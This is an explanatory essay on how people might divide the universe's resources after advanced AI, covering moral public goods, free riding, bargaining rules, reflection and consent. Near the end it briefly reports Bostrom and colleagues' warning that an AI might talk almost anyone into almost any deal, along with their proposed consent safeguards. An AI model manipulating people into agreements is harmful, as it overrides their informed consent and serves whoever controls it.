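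Even if every owner were honest, each person who shared Eve's values would do better if only the others gave up some of their shares to prevent suffering. The galaxies would be just as free of suffering, and that person could keep their own share for something else.

### A million owners

The same difficulty affects anything that many people value regardless of where it exists or who pays for it. Relieving poverty in distant countries is an example today. Economists have discussed such goods at least since Milton Friedman, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano named them moral public goods. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that they could largely determine how good the future is.

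In its main example, a million people each own a galaxy. An owner can use their galaxy privately, perhaps to run copies of themselves, or fill it with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Private use is worth 1 to the owner and nothing to anyone else, while a galaxy devoted to the common good is worth a thousandth to each of the million people, including the owner.

An owner acting alone gets 1 from private use and 0.001 from devoting their galaxies to the common good, so every owner chooses private use and ends up with 1. If they all devote their galaxies to the common good, each gets a million times 0.001, or 1,000.

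In general, if N people each value private use r times as much as the common good, cooperating multiplies what everyone gets by N/r, so they gain if N is greater than r and lose if it is smaller. With only 500 owners in this example, each would get half a point from the common good, which is less than they would get from using their galaxy privately.

Few other trades could produce such large gains. Two people with linear values who blend what they want, as in the blissful and wise society described earlier, can at most double what each of them gets. To produce a thousandfold gain, a blend would have to be close to ideal for a thousand different sets of values, but the common good only has to be something that everyone values slightly. If people can cooperate, what they all happen to value may therefore matter more than how selfish they are.

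Forethought also works through a case in which people want ordinary comforts as well. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each person values the first dollars spent on their comforts highly, but further dollars soon add little. Each person also values a dollar spent on their private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the common good. Someone who spends x dollars on comforts and y on private projects gets a utility of √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g, where g is everyone's total spending on the common good.

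| | Comforts | Private projects | Common good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no cooperation | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, full cooperation | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When everyone cooperates, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the common good. That is worth 0.05 to them, twice as much as a dollar spent on a private project, so people give up all their private projects and some of their comforts.

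### Why people might not pay

Cooperation is hard to maintain because each owner does better by breaking the agreement, which economists call free riding. If one of the million owners uses their galaxy privately while everyone else funds the common good, they get 1 from their own galaxy and 999.999 from the others. Their total is 1,000.999, compared with 1,000 if they contribute. If every owner does the same, each gets only 1.

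A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove the temptation to leave the common good to others, because a single refusal would cancel it. But one person could then cancel it out of spite or by mistake. If only 90 per cent of people need to sign, each person has a reason to hope that enough others will sign without them. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people value the common good a hundredth as much as private use, such a contract would succeed only about a third of the time.

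The same calculation gives the million owners about a four-in-five chance of success. If they valued private use 100,000 times as much as the common good, full cooperation would still make everyone ten times better off. But only about 89 per cent of them would sign, so the contract would almost never reach 90 per cent.

Variations on these contracts have similar weaknesses. Even if signers get a small bonus when the contract fails, people can still hope that it will succeed without them. Matching people's contributions requires an outside source of money. Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that, among certain one-off schemes, no voluntary one can guarantee that everyone contributes. Forethought has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, in which people could see who had already contributed.

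Advanced technology could create a new way to free-ride. Before anyone drew up a contract, Dan could alter his own mind so that he no longer cared about the common good. The others would leave him out because he would refuse to sign, but he would still get what his earlier self wanted. They could announce that the contract would include everyone who had ever cared about the common good, but Dan might alter himself before the announcement, so the two sides would be in another race to commit first.

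Social pressure might work in communities of hundreds or thousands of people, but Forethought doubts it would work on a much larger scale, so it favours taxes. A government could collect money from everyone and let people vote on how to spend it, or it could require each owner to devote part of their own galaxy to the common good, so that nothing would have to travel back to Earth. However, taxes would make people pay for things they didn't value, and a minority's favourite cause might get nothing.

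People might also contribute without being forced if they saw their choice as evidence of what similar people would choose. Beyond the reachable universe, there may be enormous numbers of minds that reason much as humans do. If Dan thinks his decision to free-ride is evidence that all of them will free-ride too, he can't expect to benefit from their generosity. On this view, even a dictator who owned everything might fund the common good. But this argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and Forethought's writers disagree about how strong the effect would be.

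A minimum code can also be a moral public good. Suppose each of the million owners could get 1 per cent more out of their galaxy by using methods that cause suffering, and each loses a ten-millionth of a point for every galaxy where someone uses them. Nobody acting alone would give up the extra 0.01 to avoid such a tiny loss. But if everyone uses these methods, each owner loses 0.1 and ends up with 0.91 instead of 1, so they would all vote for a ban. If most people care about suffering even this little, Eve may get more from their votes than from trading her own galaxies.

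### Many owners or few

If people have linear values, the model favours dividing resources widely, because an owner will give up private use only if enough others do the same. If the 26 richest people owned the whole universe, they would agree to fund a common good only if they valued private use less than 26 times as much as the common good. With 8.3 billion owners, this ratio could be as high as 8.3 billion. Forethought thinks ratios in the thousands or millions are quite plausible, and ratios in the billions somewhat plausible.

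This argument for equal shares doesn't depend on who deserves what, but it is also an argument against giving owners complete control. If everyone has an equal share and nobody can tax them, they may fund less of the common good than a single owner would. Suppose each person wants one galaxy for private use and would devote any others to something that everyone values. A single owner would give all but one of the 20 billion galaxies to the common good, while 8.3 billion equal owners would keep one each and give about 11.7 billion. If the equal owners could cooperate and cared enough about the common good, they might give up their private galaxies as well.

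The result also depends on whether people give more when their giving does more good. People today rarely give more of their income to charity when they learn that a donation can do far more good than they thought. If people always devote a fixed fraction of their resources to the common good, neither cooperation nor a wider division will change the total devoted to it.

People may also prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. Someone who values their own nation's good 100 times as much as humanity's would rather join a billion fellow citizens than ten billion people from everywhere. A good that most people share may be worthless or harmful to the rest. Forethought's examples are punishing wrongdoers too harshly, which it considers bad, and turning large parts of space into nature preserves, which it considers worthless. Chloe would gladly vote for the preserves, which Ana would then have to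 contribute resources to.

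## Whether people's reflective selves would agree to a division

A designer with enough power could impose any of these rules. The hope is that nobody would have to, because people who never agree on what is good might still agree on how to divide the reachable universe.

The hope is that there is some division that everyone's extrapolated volition would accept. Ana would still see Chloe's empty galaxies as a waste, and Chloe would still mourn every galaxy that Ana filled, but both would sign the same agreement after learning the facts and thinking for as long as they liked.

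Accepting a division could just mean preferring it to what happens if the talks fail. If Ana and Ben get nothing without a deal, they would both prefer any division that gives each of them something. But to reach a deal, they also have to stop holding out for a better division, and most of the reasons for hope have little bearing on whether they would.

### Wishes that cost almost nothing

A very rich civilization could fulfil many wishes with a tiny part of its resources. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive. This would cost 5 per cent of world output if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which would take about six doublings.

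Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a planner who cares a lot about giving people cheap meat and a little about animals. The planner allows factory farming while the economy is small, but acts against it once the economy is large enough that doing so costs little by comparison. A planner who cared nothing for animals would never do this, however rich the world became. So they think that in a world of such plenty, what matters most is that powerful people have at least a little generosity. They call this minimum epsilon-magnanimity, after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small positive number.

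Today's billionaires would probably give away a small share of the universe. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion a year. That is about 6 per cent of the income, which Forethought takes as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic. But 6 per cent of the reachable universe would be 1.2 billion galaxies, which could satisfy many modest wishes if the donors cared about them.

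The argument covers only wishes that compete with other wishes for resources and that hardly anyone opposes for other reasons. It doesn't cover Eve's wish, which would restrict what other owners do.

It also depends on how many people are like Ben. An equal split would give each person 2.4 galaxies. Suppose instead that every Ben would settle for one galaxy, and the Anas divide the rest. If nine people in ten are Bens, each Ana gets about 15 galaxies. If half are Bens, each Ana gets 3.8. If only one in ten is a Ben, each Ana gets 2.6, hardly more than an equal share. Forethought thinks that great wealth and long reflection with AI's help could each turn more people into Anas.

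### A sure share or a chance at everything

Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be certain of having power over their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of power over ten lives. They don't cite a survey, but the claim is plausible. People with this preference have the same reason as the cautious countries described earlier to agree to share before anyone knows who will build the most powerful AI.

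Ana would be just as happy to gamble, so she gains from an agreement only if it leaves more to divide, for instance by avoiding a war.

Another argument is based on fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to the risk that it kills everyone, so Bostrom and colleagues think she is owed some of the benefits if it goes well. This is a good reason to include her, but it doesn't settle whether her share should be 2.4 galaxies or something much smaller, such as a pension.

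### Dividing an empire between two faiths

People with irreconcilable beliefs have agreed to divide territory before. In 1555, after years of conflict in the Holy Roman Empire, Catholics and Lutherans agreed to the Peace of Augsburg without changing their religious beliefs. It let most princes choose one of the two faiths for their own lands, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave.

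The settlement mostly held for six decades. But it left out the Calvinists, and people disputed what should happen when the ruler of church lands converted. Both problems contributed to the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions. The Peace of Westphalia, in 1648, included the Calvinists and used the situation in 1624 to decide who could worship where. After that, a prince who converted could no longer require his subjects to convert too.

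John Rawls called this kind of truce a modus vivendi. Each side keeps to it only because it can't win. He thought people could come to value toleration for its own sake, as many Europeans eventually did, but that took generations in which no faith was strong enough to crush the others. A government that controlled the only superintelligent AI might never face a rival it couldn't crush.

### Ten metres and a hundred miles

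People's values may look more compatible today than they would after reflection. Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart.

Much of today's agreement is about means. Nearly everyone values health because it helps with nearly everything else. Once everyone is healthy, people who think pleasure makes a life good will want different things from people who think satisfying desires does. For example, the most pleasant life possible might be a state of bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy.

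Social pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, under pressure from the American government and after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People who own separate galaxies might feel much less such pressure.

Better reasoning would remove factual mistakes and contradictions, but people would still have to decide how to reflect, including whether to trust their first intuitions or prefer simple theories, and whether to limit how much their views can change. If there is no moral truth, Forethought sees little reason to expect people to reach the same conclusions. Even if there is one, people who learned it might find it so alien that they would decline to act on it.

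Joe Carlsmith's essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) discusses a common fear about AI, that a powerful system with slightly wrong values would create a future worth almost nothing to people. Carlsmith asks why, if small differences matter that much, anyone should trust other humans with the same power, since their values also differ from one's own. This argument can't settle how much human values would differ on reflection, which is a factual question.

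None of this directly defeats the hope that people would agree to a division, because that hope doesn't depend on their agreeing about what is good. If their values diverge widely, a separate share looks more attractive, since any common plan would probably suit somebody else. But people who reflect separately could also reach different answers to open questions about fairness, such as who counts and whether to equalize resources or satisfaction. Agreeing on a rule may still be easier than agreeing on what is good, because there are far fewer plausible rules than possible experiences, and people can accept a rule that isn't their favourite.

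### The argument moves up a level

When Ana and Ben divided the whole universe, her share was 75 per cent under the sum rule, 67 under Nash's, 62 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and 50 under equal division. They are dividing one resource, so any rule that gives her more gives him less. She therefore ranks the four rules in that order and Ben ranks them in the opposite order, even if they agree about all the facts and about what fairness means.

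They could use one of the four rules to choose among them, but each rule ranks its own division first. The 75 per cent division has the largest sum of utilities, for example, and the 67 per cent division has the largest product. They could average their proposals instead. If Ana proposed 75 per cent and Ben proposed 50, she would get 62.5. But then Ana and Ben would each have a reason to look for a more extreme rule to propose.

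Eric van Damme studied a more careful procedure in *The Nash Bargaining Solution Is Optimal* (1986). Each person names a rule and claims what it would give them. If they can't both have what they claim, they rule out every outcome that gives someone more than their claim, then apply their rules again to what remains. They repeat this until their claims converge, and if that never happens, both get nothing.

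Suppose Ana names Nash's rule and Ben names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Nash's rule keeps giving Ana 67 per cent, because removing other outcomes doesn't change its result. Ben's rule depends on the most each of them could get, which has now changed. It gives Ana 64 per cent in the second round and 66 in the third, and keeps moving towards 67, so Ben ends up with Nash's division. Van Damme showed that, under his conditions, if one person names Nash's rule, the other can't do better than to name it too.

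Those conditions strongly affect the result, because people may name only rules that work from the parties' utilities and give the same answer whatever units measure them. That excludes the sum rule, which Ana likes best, and equal division, which Ben likes best. If Ben could insist on half the galaxies in every round, the answers would never converge. The procedure also favors rules whose answers don't depend on outcomes that are no longer available. This is the most disputed feature of Nash's rule, so Ben could reasonably object to the procedure for the same reason that he objects to the rule.

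### The answer everyone expects

Drexler hoped that people would settle on equal shares because that answer stands out, much as two friends who have to meet in Paris but can't contact each other might both go to the Eiffel Tower. Schelling goodness applies this idea to morality. For a group of beings, the Schelling answer to a moral question, such as whether stealing is good or bad, is the one most of them would give if they were all trying to give the same answer.

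In the broadest version, the group includes beings from civilizations all over the cosmos. The argument that they would settle on "stealing is bad" is that families, nations and whole civilizations all tend to last and grow when their members respect each other's boundaries.

But what stands out depends on who is answering. A Parisian might go to the square in front of Notre-Dame. A civilization that robs only outsiders might find it strange to ask about stealing in general, and give different answers for insiders and outsiders. If a central AI ran a whole civilization of smaller agents and switched them off whenever it liked, stealing might never come up as a moral question.

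An equal split probably stands out most to two people dividing the universe. But "equal" could mean half of the galaxies each or equal satisfaction, which would give Ana 62 per cent of the galaxies. Governments might first think of equal shares per country.

Ana can also see that half each is the expected answer and still ask for 75 per cent. Similarly, people in a religious town may all know that they are expected to say sex before marriage is wrong, while most of them have sex before marriage anyway. The friends in Paris care much more about meeting than about where they meet, whereas Ana could gain another quarter of the universe by rejecting the obvious answer.

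### What people call a good compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer Nash's rule or the sum rule. They asked American adults to imagine that their local health department wanted opinions on three proposals. Each proposal would help three equally large groups by different amounts, measured in units such as dollars saved per visit or years of life gained. Participants chose the "best compromise".

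In one case, a proposal would save each of three groups $51 a visit, while another would save two of them $101 each and the third $1. The second proposal has the larger total savings, $203 against $153, but the product of the three groups' savings is much larger under the first, 132,651 against 10,201.

Participants saw either the numbers alone or the numbers with charts that showed the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants and produced 216 answers to questions on which the rules disagreed. With numbers alone, 54 per cent of the answers matched Nash's rule and 17 per cent matched the sum. With the area charts, 76 per cent matched Nash's rule and 12 per cent matched the sum, although one might have expected those charts to help the sum rule. Guessing would have matched each rule a third of the time.

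People who saw only numbers seem to have struggled. When both rules favoured the same proposal, they chose it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people who saw area charts.

The main questions were also narrower than they look. Every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. With those numbers and three equal groups, the sum and the product rank two proposals in opposite orders only when one proposal gives every group 51 and the other gives two groups 101 and the third 1. So the main result is that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing for the sake of a larger total. Moore and colleagues found the same trend with more varied numbers. People also preferred Nash's rule to a sum with a penalty for inequality, and to a rule that does as much as possible for the worst-off group.

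This is decent evidence against the sum rule, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether Ana should get 67 per cent or 50, because none of the four rules leaves her or Ben with almost nothing. The participants could also compare everyone's benefits in dollars or years, while Ana's and Ben's benefits have no common unit. And the participants had nothing to gain from their answers.

### Not knowing whether you are Ana or Ben

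One way to make Ana and Ben impartial is to ask what they would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of them they were. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose whatever gives the highest average utility. Here, that means giving Ana 75 per cent and Ben 25 per cent, for an average of 0.625. Equal division averages slightly less, 0.604.

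But this is the sum rule again, so it depends on units in the same way. It gives 75 per cent only because both utilities run from 0 to 1, which assumes that being Ana with the whole universe is exactly as good as being Ben with the whole universe.

Rawls thought people behind the veil would try to make the worst position as good as possible. Applied to utility on the same scales, this gives Ana 62 per cent, the share at which she and Ben do equally well. Rawls himself compared people by their rights and resources, which suggests an equal split when the total is fixed. So the veil can support three of the four answers, depending on how people are supposed to reason behind it and what they compare.

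It is also unclear what the person behind the veil wants. If Ana forgets her name but keeps her values, she still wants as many flourishing lives as possible, whoever she turns out to be. If she forgets her values too, her reflective self has little reason to feel bound by what she would choose without them.

The uncertainty that Bostrom and colleagues describe avoids this problem because people really don't know who will have power, and each can judge an agreement by their own values. But Ben knows that he is Ben, so he and Ana could agree not to let power decide and still argue about 75 and 50.

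### Bargaining early or late

Forethought points out that Nash's rule can give different results at different times. When Ana and the Ben with the smaller appetite divided ten galaxies, the rule gave him 1.3, because he gained little from anything beyond the first galaxy or so. Now suppose they wait until he already has all he needs for a good life. He might then value each additional galaxy equally, perhaps because he wants more and more monuments to his family. In that case, he and Ana would split ten further galaxies five each. So Ana should want to bargain now, while Ben would do better to wait.

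*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives a reason for both sides to think before they bargain. In its example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. They seem to have to either fight over it or split it, until they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind.

The same idea applies to one person. Suppose Ana values settling a galaxy at 10 points. With more thought, she sees that one way of settling it is worth 14 and another is worth 6. The average hasn't changed, but she can now choose the better way.

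For two people who use Nash's rule, London and Mohseni offer a proof that both can expect more if they refine their values first. They make several assumptions:

- The two people start in identical positions, with equal fallbacks and one resource to split.
- Reflection reveals that the resource has two aspects, like the seeds and the rind, and the two people might care about them in different proportions.
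- The value each person gets from the two aspects adds up, and more of either aspect brings smaller and smaller gains.
- Neither person expects reflection to make an option look better or worse on average.
- Reflection costs almost nothing, and both people know all of this.

The more people's wants differ, the more they gain from a division. If an arborist wanted only a fruit's seeds and a baker wanted only its rind, each could have everything they wanted.

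One step in the proof assumes that Nash's rule never gives anyone less when new agreements become possible, which is not true in general. In the earlier comparison with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Nash's rule gave Ben 5 points less after the invention made new agreements possible.

Suppose Grace and Frank are splitting a resource that turns out to combine sunlight and living space. Half of the sunlight is as much as either can use, but more space is always better. Before reflecting, each expects a utility of 0.75 from half of everything. Grace then finds that sunlight makes up 60 per cent of what she cares about and space 40 per cent, while Frank finds the reverse. Nash's rule gives Frank about 92 per cent of the space, which leaves him with a utility of 0.95 and Grace with 0.63.

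If each was equally likely to end up caring more about space, both could expect 0.79 beforehand, so the theorem's conclusion holds in this case. But Grace will wish they had bargained first. People who want the benefits of reflection may therefore need to agree to reflect, and to accept the result, before they know what they will find.

The theorem also covers only people who work out the details of what they already want. If reflection made Ben's value linear, Ana's share of the universe under Nash's rule would fall from 67 per cent to 50, so she would be worse off if she gave him time to reflect.

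London and Mohseni conclude that when thinking longer means losing something, people should stop once they expect to lose more than they would gain by continuing. A year's delay puts about four galaxies in 20 billion out of reach, so for questions this large, people could have reason to keep thinking for a very long time.

### Betting on who is right

People who disagree about facts can make deals that they wouldn't make if they knew more. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who build a robot to act for both of them. It will find a cake and decide who gets it. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them and half is worth 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure the tint will be green.

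If Alice is 90 per cent sure that the tint is red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green, and each values the whole cake at 30 and half at 20, both would accept a bet on the tint. Each gets 20 if the robot always splits the cake, but expects 27 if it gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green. Both prefer the bet, although one of them will end up with nothing. If each were only 60 per cent sure, they would expect 18 from the bet and would rather split the cake.

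Critch proves that if no other plan would be better than the robot's for both people, by their own beliefs, the robot must change the weight it gives each person's wishes as it observes things. After each observation, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the observation. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the robot sees a red tint that Alice thought nine times as likely as Bob did. The weights become nine to one in her favour. A second observation that she also thought nine times as likely would make them 81 to one.

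Ana and Ben could make similar bets about whether distant galaxies already contain aliens, or about how many people's values will turn out to be linear. Over time, whoever predicted worse could lose almost all influence over what happens.

The result assumes that both people know what the other believes and still disagree. If their reflective selves knew all the relevant facts, they would have much less to bet on. A bet that looks good to both people today might therefore not appeal to their reflective selves, and the loser could fairly say that the bet exploited their ignorance.

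Critch also notes that a plan can pass his test even if the parties would not agree to it. A robot that served only Alice would pass, because any change that helped Bob might leave her worse off. The parties still need to consider what each would get without a deal.

### A creed for ever

If people divide the universe before they reflect, some may never reflect. A galaxy's owner could order the AI that runs it to teach one religion forever and keep anyone from doubting that religion. Readers debated this danger when the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*.

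Forethought expects that many people would accept only reflection that can't overturn their starting beliefs, such as religious or environmentalist beliefs, or the belief that human beings come above everything else. It compares these people to politicians, who choose advisers to help carry out their programme rather than to tell them that their values are wrong.

A designer could forbid owners to do anything irreversible until they had thought for, say, a century. Someone who believes that doubt is a sin would see this as an attack on their faith and refuse to sign. The delay would also favor Chloe over Ana, whose settlers would have to wait.

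A milder rule would let owners make their own beliefs permanent, but not the beliefs of people born in their shares. The Peace of Westphalia gave subjects somewhat similar protection from having to convert when their prince did. Believers might still object, since most religions expect parents to pass on their faith. The rule's designer would have to decide when teaching children a faith becomes preventing them from ever thinking otherwise.

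### Who signs for Ben

Suppose Ben's reflective self agrees to take a third of the universe, but Ben wants half when he hears about it. It isn't obvious that the agreement binds him.

Forethought's example is someone choosing a birthday present for their partner. They might suspect that after endless ethical reflection, they could no longer justify putting their partner ahead of strangers, but few people would let that future self decide how to spend the money. Forethought suspects that many people would see their ideal selves as alien and ignore their advice. Explaining the ideal selves' reasons might not help, just as it would be hard to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy matters.

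People defer to better-informed versions of themselves about how to get what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants the box with the diamond in it, even if he has mistakenly chosen another. Ben's reflective self has a strong claim to judge whether a threat is a bluff or how long a galaxy's stars will last, but a weaker claim to decide that Ben should stop caring about his family, unless Ben already hopes to change in that way.

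There may also be more than one reflective Ben. Forethought imagines each person running billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and by different methods. Some of these versions of Ben might want one galaxy, while others might want as many as they can get. They would have to settle that dispute before any of them could negotiate with Ana.

The present Ben could be asked to consent, but his consent might mean little. Bostrom and colleagues warn that an AI might become able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent should perhaps count only if the person had a capable AI adviser or an AI guardian had approved the deal. Either safeguard would protect Ben from Ana's negotiator, but would do less to protect him from his own reflective self, who might spend years explaining why a third is enough and whose advice he has good reason to trust.

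A designer could let the reflective selves negotiate and give each living person the right to refuse the result and take an equal share. No other fallback protects Ben as well, and Ana might object that it is effectively the rule he already prefers. She would be right if they had only one resource to divide.
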